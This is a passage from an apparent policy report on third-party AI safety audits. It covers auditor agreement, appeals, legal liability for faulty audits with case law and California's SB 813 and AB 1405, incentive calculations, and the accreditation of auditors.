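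The table is more informative than the kappa. Of the 20 claims that at least one team rejected, both teams rejected only eight, so a developer with a doubtful claim would have a good chance of finding a team that accepts it. The two teams are about equally strict, so a difference in strictness doesn't explain the 12 split decisions, and someone has to read them to find the cause. If, for example, nine of them depend on whether testers tried hard enough, the field needs a better definition of effort, and the other criteria can stay as they are.

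Kappa also depends on how common bad claims are. If both teams had approved the same 38 claims and each had rejected a different six of the remaining 12, they would still have agreed on 76%, but kappa would have been slightly below zero. The claims used in this exercise should therefore include plenty of weak ones.

The teams could agree closely and still be wrong. If they both approved 40 claims and both rejected eight, and each team alone approved one more, kappa would rise to about 0.86. But if ten of the jointly approved claims rested on the same faulty scoring program, which neither team checked, both teams would be wrong about all ten. Auditors who took the same course, read the same summary or came from the same few laboratories are especially likely to share a mistake. The organisers can look for shared mistakes by planting claims with known faults and by giving one team the raw data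 and the other the developer's summary.

### Who could hear an appeal

A developer that thinks a finding is wrong first needs a chance to correct the facts. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to do this without being able to influence the conclusions. The auditor could log every change made at the company's request; METR does roughly this. The corrections will still favour the developer, because it will report errors that hurt it and no outsider sees the draft to catch errors in its favour.

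Disputes about judgement need someone else. Illinois has no disciplinary board for auditors, so there is no obvious place to take one. Several bodies could do part of the job:

- A reviewer inside the audit firm is quick and already has access, but will be reluctant to embarrass a colleague.
- The developer's own governing bodies could order another review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside group that helps to choose the company's board, may ask for an external review of its risk reports. It had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*.
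- A court can decide whether a developer broke the law, but usually long afterwards, and judges would need experts to explain the evidence.
- A legislature can demand documents. thezvi wants Congress to obtain the unredacted METR report by subpoena. This could work for one exceptional case, but not as a routine.
- A standing panel of experts, sworn to secrecy and with access to the full file, could decide within weeks.

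The panel looks like the best choice for most disputes, and the supervisory body that Brundage and colleagues propose could appoint it. The panel would have to decide how much to defer to the auditor. If it judged everything again, the losing side would always appeal, and the panel's decision would only add another opinion. It would do better to correct factual errors freely, check whether the auditor followed the decision rules, and overturn a judgement only if no competent auditor could have reached it from that evidence. Under this standard, the panel would probably uphold the finding on Model 7 but tell the auditor to specify the number of copies next time.

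Employees, officials and researchers should also be able to appeal, because a developer will never challenge a report that is too favourable to it. They will rarely know enough to appeal if they have seen only a redacted copy, so the panel could also pick some favourable reports at random and read the complete files.

### When good records flatter a weak judgement

This procedure can make a poor judgement look rigorous, because the file has dated rules, numbered claims and a percentage for each. The team may have made up its mind in the first week and written the reasons afterwards, or set decision rules that any developer would pass. Kim and colleagues warn that organisations may use assessments for performative compliance, going through the motions without changing anything. Length makes such problems harder to spot, because hardly anyone will read 300 pages closely enough to find the sentence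 on which the conclusion depends. Candour can also count against a company, as it seemed to in Europe's platform audits.

Documentation is no substitute for skill, as the objection says, but METR's reviews are evidence that it can expose weakness as well as hide it. Anthropic's staff survey looked solid until someone compared it with another record. If the company had written only that its experts were confident, METR would have had nothing to compare. Finding the weakness still took a reader as expert as METR, with time to ask more than two dozen questions. Without such a reader, a long file protects a weak auditor very well.

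Some easy checks would reduce the incentive to write reasons that played no part in the judgement. The auditor could put the whole argument on one page and attach the raw evidence for anyone who wants to rerun the analysis. A supervisor could count how often the second team changes a conclusion. If it never does in 50 cases, it is probably not judging independently. An outside expert could try to work out the conclusion from a file that omits it. If the expert can't, or confidently reaches the opposite conclusion, the written reasons were not the ones that decided the matter.

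Auditors could also make small predictions that will soon prove right or wrong. METR recommended in 2025 that Anthropic make more predictions about how its models would perform. The auditor of Model 7 might give a 70% chance that no outside researcher will publish a way around its biology filter within three months. After 40 such predictions, a reader can compare the stated chances with what happened. An auditor whose 70% predictions come true only half the time is overconfident. The comparison can expose bad judgement that a reader might miss in well-written files, though it doesn't measure skill at judging rare catastrophes, which may be different.

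## Settling who is liable when an audit is wrong

Suppose the auditor of Model 7 had overlooked how small the blind trial was and had reported that the biology tests were adequate. Suppose also that in 2030 a criminal used the model to produce a pathogen that killed 60 people. The developer could sue the auditor for selling it a poor audit. The victims' families could sue the auditor too, although they never hired it. They could also sue the developer, which would cite the favourable report as evidence that it took care. Different rules govern these lawsuits, and a contract clause that protects the auditor from its client may not protect it from the families.

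No court appears to have decided who is liable for a faulty AI safety audit, so lawyers have to reason from cases about accountants, product certifiers and credit rating agencies. In *Liability Rules and Standards*, part of a 2024 report, the US telecommunications agency NTIA asked whether auditors should be liable for faulty audits as "public fiduciaries" as well as to their clients. It expected courts, regulators and legislatures to work out the answer.

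### When the developer sues its auditor

A client's claim starts from the contract. According to Casebriefs' summary of *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche, Niven & Co*, accountants owe their client a legal duty to certify without fraud and a contractual duty to use proper care. The contract can limit what the client recovers for carelessness by leaving the biology tests out of the audit's scope, excluding compensation for lost profits, or capping damages at the audit fee. If the fee was $2 million and the developer has paid the families $300 million, such a cap would let the developer recover at most $2 million.

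The developer may not recover even that. Courts often reduce or reject a client's claim if the client helped cause the error, and a developer usually knows more about its tests than its auditor does. If the developer's own engineers decided that six altered copies were enough for the trial, the auditor will argue that those engineers were better placed to notice the problem.

A cap doesn't bind the families, because they never agreed to it. Auditors may therefore ask for an indemnity, under which the client pays any claims that outsiders bring against the auditor. The auditor then depends on its client's solvency and goodwill. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, does not consider accountants independent if a client indemnifies them against their own negligence. The audit clause in the Illinois General Assembly's Act does not mention caps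 or indemnities, although an indemnity worth hundreds of millions of dollars might count as a forbidden "financial interest".

### When injured people sue the auditor

The families can't sue under the Illinois Act or, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes, under New York's RAISE Act. They would have to sue under ordinary negligence law, which treats lost money and physical injury differently.

The best-known American case about lost money concerns the accounting firm Touche, Niven & Company. It certified the accounts of a company called Fred Stern and supplied 32 numbered copies, knowing that Stern would show them to banks and other creditors. Stern was insolvent, and a lender that had relied on the certificate sued the accountants. According to EBSCO's *Ultramares Case Establishes Liability for Auditors*, a jury awarded the lender $187,576, but New York's highest court ruled for the accountants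 on the negligence claim. In *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche*, Cardozo (1931) feared that a single blunder could expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The lender could still pursue a fraud claim, because a jury may infer fraud from gross negligence.

Many states now allow somewhat more claims, following section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law by the American Law Institute. Under this section, someone who carelessly supplies false information for use in business is liable for the financial losses of people who justifiably rely on it. But the claimant must usually belong to a limited group that the supplier meant to inform, or knew the client would inform. A bank that the auditor knew would read the report before lending to the developer might qualify. An investor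 who found the report on the developer's website probably wouldn't. Where someone has a public duty to provide information, the section protects everyone the duty was meant to benefit. An investor could argue that the Illinois audit is done under such a duty, but legislators wrote the Act to prevent catastrophes rather than investors' losses.

None of this fits the families well, because they never read the report and their main loss isn't financial. They do better under the rules on physical injury. In 1916, well before the case about Stern's accounts, New York's highest court allowed an injured driver to sue a car manufacturer he had no contract with. In 1985 the same court recalled that "dangerous instrumentalities" had long been an exception to the rule that only a contracting party can sue, in a passage reproduced by Alexi, a legal research service.

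#### Careless inspections

Section 324A of the *Restatement* covers someone who undertakes a service for another that they should recognise as necessary to protect third parties. A provider who performs the service carelessly is liable for physical harm to those third parties if the carelessness increased the risk, if the provider had taken over a duty the client owed them, or if somebody relied on the service.

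The families would struggle to show that the audit increased the risk from Model 7 if the developer would have kept the model online anyway. The auditor also didn't take over the developer's duty of care, because it only checked the developer's work. The families have a better chance of showing that the developer relied on the audit. An internal email such as "the auditors are satisfied, so cancel the larger trial" would be excellent evidence of this. The auditor could argue that a criminal caused the deaths, but that argument is weak when the purpose of the audit was to prevent this kind of crime.

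Courts have held inspectors liable on similar reasoning. In *Nelson v. Union Wire Rope* (1964), the Illinois Supreme Court, applying Florida law, upheld a verdict against an insurer that had carelessly inspected a building site where a hoist later fell on workers. Illinois then extended the immunity in its workers' compensation law to insurers and safety consultants. Courts could similarly decide that AI auditors owe a duty of care, and legislators could then protect those auditors from liability.

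Product certifiers have also faced claims. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeal court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. The magazine had told the public that it had examined the shoes, although it had not made or sold them.

The case of PIP, a French manufacturer of breast implants, is closer to an AI audit. PIP secretly filled implants with cheap industrial silicone, and hundreds of thousands of women received them. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before TÜV's announced visits. Claimants argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. The European Court of Justice held in 2017 that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or examine business records, but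 had to act on any evidence that the product might not meet the requirements. The court left liability to national law, under which the German claimant in that case lost. French courts changed position several times before the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent.

An AI auditor who accepts the developer's list of models without checking computing records is in much the same position. Under the European ruling, the auditor might not be liable until something looked wrong, such as a release announcement for a model that isn't on the list.

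Illinois law may also treat a licensed accountant and a specialist non-profit differently for the same mistake. The state's Public Accounting Act protects licensed accountants from negligence claims by people who aren't their clients, unless the accountant knew that the client mainly wanted the work to benefit or influence the person who is suing. A specialist non-profit has no such protection, and it is unclear whether an accountant who assesses biology tests would have it.

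### Due care without a professional standard

In a negligence case, a professional must normally show the skill of a reasonably competent member of the profession, which courts judge by customary practice. AI safety auditors have hardly any customs yet. A court could still find an auditor negligent, though not for every mistake. It would look at what the contract promised, the methods disclosed in the auditor's report, standards from neighbouring fields, such as ISAE 3000, and expert evidence. An Illinois court would also consider the statutory requirement to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and it can treat the breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence.

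Even where an industry custom exists, it isn't decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for lacking working radios, which would have let the crews hear storm warnings. Few tugboat owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag in adopting available precautions.

The auditor of Model 7 would probably be found liable for accepting such a small trial. No AI standard set a minimum number of copies, but any statistician could have warned the auditor that a trial of six proves little, and failing to ask would be careless in any field. The outcome is less certain if the auditor knew this but accepted the trial for the biologist's reason, which an expert could reasonably hold. The lack of a standard therefore matters more for disputed judgements than for basic checks, because a court would have to decide for itself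 how far experts can reasonably disagree.

It would do so in 2031, knowing that 60 people had died, and hindsight makes almost any warning look obvious. The auditor's best protection is a dated file with the decision rules, the evidence on both sides and the dissent. That file is also the families' best source of evidence. The Illinois General Assembly exempted auditors' working papers that reach the state from freedom-of-information requests, but that clause doesn't mention court orders. An auditor that had to leave all its notes at the developer's office would need its former client to provide them for its defence.

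TechNet's complaint about missing standards has some merit here, because without them an auditor can't easily predict what a court will expect and an insurer can't easily price the risk. Auditors will probably respond by adding more disclaimers, like those that undermined some of Europe's platform audits.

### "It was only our opinion"

An auditor accused of misleading people can reply that a judgement isn't a fact and so can't be false. Rating agencies have used this defence for decades, describing their ratings as opinions about the future protected by the constitutional right to free speech. American courts often agreed when the agencies had published the ratings widely. But in *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley* (2009), which concerned ratings given to a select group of investors, a federal court in New York refused to treat the ratings as protected speech. It held that a rating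 could support a claim if the agency did not believe it or had no factual basis for it.

The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a company's statements to investors. The Court held that an honest opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about how they formed it. For example, a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful may mislead investors if it never consulted a lawyer.

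By this reasoning, "in our opinion, the tests were adequate" implies that the auditor seriously examined the test results. If nobody on the team opened them, the sentence is misleading, however sincerely the auditor believed it. Audit reports also contain many statements of fact, such as "We checked four of these reports against the original logs", which are true or false even if the whole document is called an opinion.

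Courts can also decide that an opinion was unreasonable. Several Australian councils lost most of the money they had put into a complicated investment to which Standard & Poor's had given its top rating. In *Bathurst Regional Council* (2012), the Federal Court of Australia found that no reasonably competent agency could have given that rating. Among other failings, the agency had taken an important figure for market volatility from the bank that created the product instead of calculating its own. An appeal court upheld the decision in 2014. The court's test is a sensible one for subjective judgements generally, because it allows competent auditors to disagree without protecting a conclusion that none of them could have reached.

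### When the rating agencies refused to sign

Liability can drive away the people a law depends on. Under the Securities Act of 1933, experts who consent to be named in the official documents for a sale of securities are liable to investors for material errors in the part they prepared, unless they prove that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds for what they wrote. An SEC rule used to exempt recognised rating agencies. Generous ratings had played a large part in the financial crisis, and in July 2010 Congress abolished the exemption through the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the crisis.

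The major agencies refused to give their consent. This immediately threatened to shut down new public sales of bonds backed by car loans and similar debts, because the SEC's rules required issuers to disclose the ratings if the sale depended on them, and issuers couldn't include the ratings without the agencies' consent.

The SEC's staff gave way within days, telling Ford's finance company that they would not recommend enforcement if it omitted the ratings. The assurance was to last until January 2011, but in November 2010 the staff extended it indefinitely. The rating agencies kept rating bonds and investors kept using the ratings, but the agencies avoided the liability that Congress had meant to impose.

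Illinois could face a similar refusal, since no firm has to take the job. If the few competent firms all decline, the state will have to tolerate unaudited developers or accept weaker auditors. But accountants have accepted liability under the same Act since the 1930s. They have detailed standards that help to define a reasonable investigation, and a company can't sell securities to the public without their audit. The rating agencies, by contrast, could keep their business without consenting, and probably expected the regulator to back down before the market collapsed. A legislature that wants auditors to accept liability should therefore define the work they must do, and avoid leaving them an easy way to sell the same conclusion without the liability.

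### How an audit affects the case against the developer

California's SB 813, the law under which the state will designate independent verification organisations, began as a plan to reward certified developers with protection from lawsuits. Under the March 2025 draft, analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), private bodies would certify AI models and applications. Certification at the time of the injury would be an affirmative defence, so a defendant who proved it would win even if they had been careless. The defence, which the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield", excluded only intentional misconduct.

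| Version of SB 813 | Effect in court | What an injured person would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification defeats the claim | Prove intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The court presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care | Produce evidence to the contrary |
| Enacted, September 2026 | An audit that follows an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive | Prove carelessness in the ordinary way |

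The committee's staff objected that the defence would protect everyone who used a certified system. In their example, a company buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. Businesses would also have a reason not to look for dangers, because knowing about them might make the harm intentional. The bill's only penalty for a lax certifier was the loss of its designation. Three advocacy groups added that the defence would still apply while the Attorney General was removing the certifier's designation.

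The audits would have been voluntary, so supporters needed to give developers a reason to buy them, and protection from lawsuits would have been a strong one. The bill's sponsor was Fathom, the non-profit that drafts such legislation. It told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify as certifiers, so it stood to gain from demand for audits.

The bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care, for developers only. The change removed the near-immunity and probably left developers little protection in its place, because an injured person already has to prove carelessness in a negligence case, and any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption could overcome it. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) records that the Judiciary Committee had approved the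 bill by 10 votes to 0, but according to BillTrack50 the bill stalled on 23 May 2025.

The version the governor signed in September 2026 contains neither protection. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The Consumer Attorneys of California told the California Senate Judiciary Committee in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company had complied with meaningful safety standards, so the clause may add little to existing law. A briefing on Mondaq calls the clause's meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Courts could equally count an audit against the developer. If an auditor warned in 2028 that six copies were too few and the developer ignored the warning, the report would be the families' strongest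 evidence.

#### Will voluntary audits become compulsory in practice?

The Business Software Alliance argues in its letter to the bill's author, *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), that companies will buy audits defensively once courts have been told to consider them. It also complains that the bill never explains who "identifies" a standard, by what process, or how a court would decide whether the standard suits the system. The alliance asks for a clause stating that neither the absence of an audit nor the failure to follow an identified standard is sufficient proof of negligence.

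The enacted law grants part of this. It creates no liability "solely" for failing to comply with a standard, but it doesn't stop an injured person from arguing that a careful company would have had one.

That argument would be available without SB 813. If a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million, it is worth buying under Hand's formula whenever it reduces the chance of a $1 billion disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. No audit could do that for a company whose software suggests email replies, so a court should give little weight to its absence. An audit might do it for a frontier developer, but those above the revenue threshold will need an Illinois audit from 2028 anyway. The alliance has a stronger objection to the unidentified standards, since a company can't sensibly decide whether to follow a standard that nobody has named.

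#### Will audits become a shield?

A comment quoted by NTIA warns of the opposite problem, "liability-washing", in which companies commission audits to escape liability. The enacted clause makes this harder than the 2025 draft did, but a report from a state-designated body may still impress jurors. They may not notice that the auditor spent three weeks on one model and gave only limited assurance.

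Judges could limit this effect by asking what the audit covered and whether the developer has changed the model since. The limits stated in the audit report would then matter in court as much as its conclusion.

### The House proposal to protect verifiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026), released in June, would require large developers to hire federally licensed verifiers, who would judge whether safeguards are adequate as well as whether developers comply. If a catastrophic risk then materialised, a verifier that was licensed when it did the audit would be immune from all claims under federal and state law for the resulting losses.

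The one exception would allow people to sue over death or serious physical injury caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct, but only in a federal court. They would have to describe each element of the claim in detail before they could demand documents from the verifier. They would then have to prove the misconduct and its effect by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases normally require. A verifier that had acted consistently with its legal obligations and the regulator's guidance could not be found to have committed wilful misconduct.

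The draft takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. One clause still requires the claimant to describe misconduct relating to the "covered countermeasure administered to or used by" the injured person, which makes no sense for an AI audit. The section on verifiers also leaves out the fund that the vaccine law set up to compensate people who can't sue.

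In the example, the families would almost certainly lose a claim against the auditor, because overlooking the size of a trial is carelessness, far short of wilful misconduct. A company whose factory had to close would have no claim against the auditor under any circumstances. The developer probably couldn't recover from its auditor either, because the immunity covers "all claims" for loss of this kind. But the draft leaves common-law claims against developers in place, so the families could still sue the developer.

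The draft's fines apply only to developers, but the federal regulator could suspend or revoke a verifier's licence, including when a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The draft also forbids verifiers to knowingly misrepresent or omit anything material in a report.

The immunity would expire three years after enactment, along with the rest of its section, unless Congress renewed it. If an auditor finished its work in the second year and a disaster came in the fifth, lawyers would dispute whether the immunity still applied. That uncertainty defeats some of the immunity's purpose, since a firm deciding whether to enter the market wants to know its liability for old audits. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass.

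Auditors have a reasonable case for some protection from liability. The Future Society, a non-profit quoted by NTIA, argued that making auditors absolutely liable would wrongly assume that they can detect novel risks. It preferred that developers, the businesses that use their models, and auditors share liability. Congress could achieve that by giving auditors much less than near-total immunity.

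### A careless auditor's calculation

Even without immunity, liability may do little to make auditors careful. Suppose an auditor can save $500,000 by skipping part of the work, but doing so adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that causes $1 billion of harm. The expected harm to society is $5 million (0.005 × $1 billion), ten times what the auditor saves.

It looks different to the auditor, who can't lose more than the contract allows or the firm owns. These invented figures assume that the auditor always loses the lawsuit, and that any cap applies to outsiders as well as the client:

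| The auditor's position | Most it can lose | Expected cost of carelessness |
|---|---|---|
| Liability capped at a $2 million fee | $2 million | $10,000 |
| No cap, but the firm has only $20 million | $20 million | $100,000 |
| No cap, and the firm has $100 million | $100 million | $500,000 |
| No cap, and the firm can pay everything | $1 billion | $5 million |

Neither of the first two auditors has a financial reason to do the extra work. Removing the liability cap multiplies the expected cost of skipping it by ten, but that is still only a fifth of what the firm saves. A firm needs $100 million at stake to break even, or $200 million if it has a 50% chance of winning in court. Reputation adds a little to the incentive, since the expected cost rises by $50,000 if a disaster would also cost the firm $10 million in future profits.

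Many auditors would do the work anyway, out of conscience and professional pride, but a liability rule should also work for a firm that is short of money in the last week of an audit.

### Insurance, capital, safe harbours and penalties

Professional liability insurance would help to pay victims, but it could make the incentive worse. If the auditor buys $100 million of cover at a price that doesn't depend on how carefully it works, its own money is no longer at risk when it is careless. If the insurer can see the carelessness, it should raise the premium by the extra expected payout, which is 0.005 × $100 million, or $500,000. That would cancel what the auditor saves by being careless. But the insurer would have to inspect the auditor's work, which confidentiality terms may prevent. These policies also usually cover only claims made during the policy year, whenever the work took place. An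 auditor that let its insurance lapse in 2029 could have no cover for a claim in 2031 about its 2028 audit.

A minimum capital requirement keeps the firm's own money at stake. To deter this omission, the requirement would have to exceed $100 million. That is more than even METR raised in its recent fundraising, so it would leave the market to the largest accounting firms and consultancies. A $10 million requirement would be easier to meet and would compensate some victims, but it would do little to deter the omission.

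A good-faith safe harbour serves a different purpose, which is to keep careful auditors in the market by protecting them when an honest judgement proves wrong. If sincerity is enough to qualify, it also protects an auditor who skipped the work, and the expected cost of carelessness falls to zero. A better rule would require the auditor to have set decision rules in advance, checked the developer's main claims against original records, obtained an independent second judgement on the hardest points, and disclosed what it left out. The auditor should have to prove that it met these conditions, because it holds the audit file. But losing this protection would still cost a careless firm only the $100,000 in the table.

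Lawmakers can also reserve the harshest penalties for recklessness, where the auditor knew of a serious risk of error and ignored it. German law caps auditors' liability for the accounts of listed companies at €16 million but removes the cap for gross negligence and intent. This is a fair compromise for AI auditors, who would know the most they could owe for an ordinary mistake. But a firm with $20 million couldn't pay much more than the cap anyway, so the penalties would have to include bans on practising and fines for the individuals responsible. Recklessness is also hard to prove, and most bad audits probably result from haste.

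When any of the four measures depends on a disaster, the penalty comes too rarely. A supervisor could fine careless work before anyone is hurt, though Illinois has no supervisor who could impose such a fine. If a supervisor inspected a quarter of all audits and always recognised the missing work, a fine of $2 million would have an expected cost of $500,000, and any larger fine would make carelessness unprofitable. A firm with $20 million could pay that. In practice, inspectors would miss some failures, so the fine would have to be larger, but it would still be a small fraction of the sums needed to deter the same auditor through lawsuits.

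## Registering, accrediting and inspecting auditors

A supervisor can act against careless auditors only if it knows who they are, can read their files and can stop them from practising. In older fields, several bodies share this work, and each checks the one below it.

### The accreditation chain

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, already has a chain of certifiers and accreditors. Two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, wrote the requirements. A certification body, usually a private company, audits a developer against them and issues a certificate. An accreditation body, such as ANAB in the United States or UKAS in Britain, decides whether the certification body is competent. Its assessors read files, interview staff and watch the certifier's auditors at work on a client's premises. Accreditation bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and accreditors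 from other countries visit to check that they follow it.

Only governments have permanent authority over accreditors, whose recognition they can withdraw. Britain and the EU countries each recognise one national accreditation body. In the United States, several private accreditors compete, so a certifier that dislikes one can apply to another. A certifier can also operate without accreditation, and a customer who sees only the word "certified" may not notice.

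The whole chain depends on the standard at the top, which AI safety audits still lack.

Accreditors could still assess part of the auditors' work. ISO/IEC 17029 sets general requirements for bodies that check whether claims are true, and accreditors already use it for bodies that verify companies' greenhouse-gas figures. An auditor could also check a developer's claim that it tested every new model before release. But someone would first have to write detailed rules for checking AI safety claims, including how the auditor looks for models the developer has not listed.

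### What an AI management certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on general rules for certifying management systems. Under those rules, a certifier may not sell advice on management systems, and someone who took no part in the audit must decide whether to grant the certificate. The certifier must return at least once a year during the certificate's three-year life. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for the audit team's knowledge of AI and for calculating audit time.

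A certificate issued under these rules is evidence that a competent outsider examined how a company manages its AI work, not that a particular model is safe. In the running example, the developer has a procedure for testing every model before release. The certifier might examine the records of four releases, find them in order and issue a certificate without looking at the twelfth model. Even if it found the gap, it might classify it as minor and accept a plan to correct it. The certificate may also cover only some of the company's products or offices.

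The general rules for certifiers forbid companies from putting a management-system certification mark on a product, or using the mark in any way that suggests the product conforms. A developer that cites its management-system certificate as proof that a new model is safe is therefore claiming more than the certifier could have meant.

### California's register

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, on auditor registration, and SB 813, on independent verification organisations (IVOs). The laws regulate auditors but don't oblige any company to hire one, although *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) refers to "new audit requirements".

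Under the text of AB 1405 that CalMatters reproduces, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. An applicant must provide:

- its name and contact details
- the California laws under which it audits
- any certifications or accreditations it holds
- a description of itself and its services in no more than 500 words
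- its standard operating procedure, with the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid

The last item is the most useful, because a rival or a researcher could read the procedure and challenge it, although the auditor may redact trade secrets. The law doesn't require the agency to verify any of the information before issuing a registration number. The agency can write further regulations and might use them to add a check. For now, someone unqualified could probably register, but they would break the law by taking on an audit without a competent team.

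The agency's website must state prominently that registration is not a state endorsement. Auditors must print their registration number on all advertisements for covered audits, but the advertisements don't have to carry the disclaimer, so some customers will mistake the number for an endorsement.

The law allows for missing standards by requiring auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards appropriate to the system "to the extent appropriate standards are available". This duty is weak at first and becomes stricter as standards appear, without another vote. Other requirements don't depend on a mature standard. The report must describe anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. The auditor must also keep the supporting documents for ten years, and an Illinois auditor who leaves every note on the developer's premises would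 find this difficult.

Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the law protects the auditor's own employees if they do. The agency may then investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Before removing an auditor, it must give written notice and a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem or contest the removal. Complaints about licensed accountants go to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back.

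This system relies heavily on complaints, but a developer won't complain about a lenient report and doesn't have to publish it. Employees of the auditor or the developer are therefore the people most likely to report a lenient audit, but they have good reasons to keep quiet.

The agency will charge annual fees that may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee, the agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees had to cover $5 million, each auditor would pay $10,000 if there were 500 of them, or $100,000 if there were 50. The higher fee could keep out small specialists. The enacted scheme may cost less, and the legislature could subsidise it.

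### When the register opens

On 18 September, nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed them up. The briefing on Mondaq gives two deadlines for establishing the register, first 1 May 2027 and then, in its closing list, 1 December 2027. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives May for the IVO criteria and December for key work on the register. December is therefore probably correct for the register, and the briefing seems to have repeated the IVO date by mistake.

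| Task | Deadline in the law | Deadline under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish application requirements, criteria and removal procedures for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Open the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | Probably 1 December 2027 |
| Stop unregistered auditors from doing covered audits | 1 January 2029 | No change |

The order can make the agency work faster, but the ban on unregistered auditors still starts on the date in the statute. Registration will therefore be voluntary for about a year, and the first Illinois audits may take place during that time.

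### Becoming an independent verification organisation

SB 813 adds a voluntary tier, called designation, for auditors who can show expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must submit their qualifications, the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and documents that let the agency verify the application. Unlike registration, designation requires an official to judge the applicant against published criteria.

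An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to write standards for the audits themselves. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the commission would have set both minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for systems that substantially exceed it. The enacted law does not create a commission. The agency must "identify and consider" existing standards when it writes the criteria for IVOs, and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The state will therefore decide who is qualified to audit frontier models before anyone has settled what such an audit should include.

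The text in CalMatters requires the agency's procedures for suspending or terminating a designation to consider six matters: failure to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the organisation's integrity, objectivity or competence. The list is sensible, but the agency needs a way to discover these failings. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report that summarises the IVO's standards and methods and describes changes in its governance and relevant funding. The law doesn't require the report to include audit files.

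The March 2025 draft of SB 813 would have given designations a renewable three-year term, but the enacted law sets no term. Without one, an organisation keeps its designation unless the state builds a case to remove it, instead of having to prove its competence again every three years. The agency could still write a term into its procedures. It has a deadline for publishing the rules but none for designating the first IVO. The text therefore doesn't support the claim in Stan (2026), *California is deciding who may verify AI*, that the law is to certify verifiers by 2028.

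### What California's experts recommended

The same executive order called for recommendations by 16 November on stronger laws. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), the questions included whether frontier developers should have to host a designated IVO in their laboratories, and whether IVOs should verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file.

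The state did publish the recommendations. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* gives the title as "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond" and the date as 16 November, and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced them two days later. They would change the position of auditors in several ways:

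- The state would write mandatory baseline standards, and independent organisations would test and verify models throughout training, development and deployment.
- IVOs would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lacked independence or technical expertise.
- Licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures, have sufficient access to the models and send the state unredacted findings.
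- The state would consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that developers no longer choose them.

The full list in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* also includes a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, instead of the current 15 days, and a power to order emergency shutdowns. None of these measures is law, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

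The recommendations would fix the two largest weaknesses in the September laws, which don't require anyone to have an audit and don't ensure that the state sees the results. They would also restore the state-written standards that were dropped from SB 813. However, the proposal to fund CalCompute, a public cloud-computing project, with a surcharge on audit fees seems unwise. It would give developers that must have an audit another reason to buy the shallowest one allowed, and none of the money would pay for supervising auditors. A levy on developers' revenue would raise the same sum without making thorough audits more expensive.

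### Who admits auditors elsewhere

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, was one of the four outside experts who advised on the recommendations. She and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had earlier proposed "regulatory markets", a version of the system of licensed, competing verifiers that Scholl criticises and Fathom promotes. To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that its methods achieve the outcomes the government has set, and it would lose the licence if they stopped doing so.

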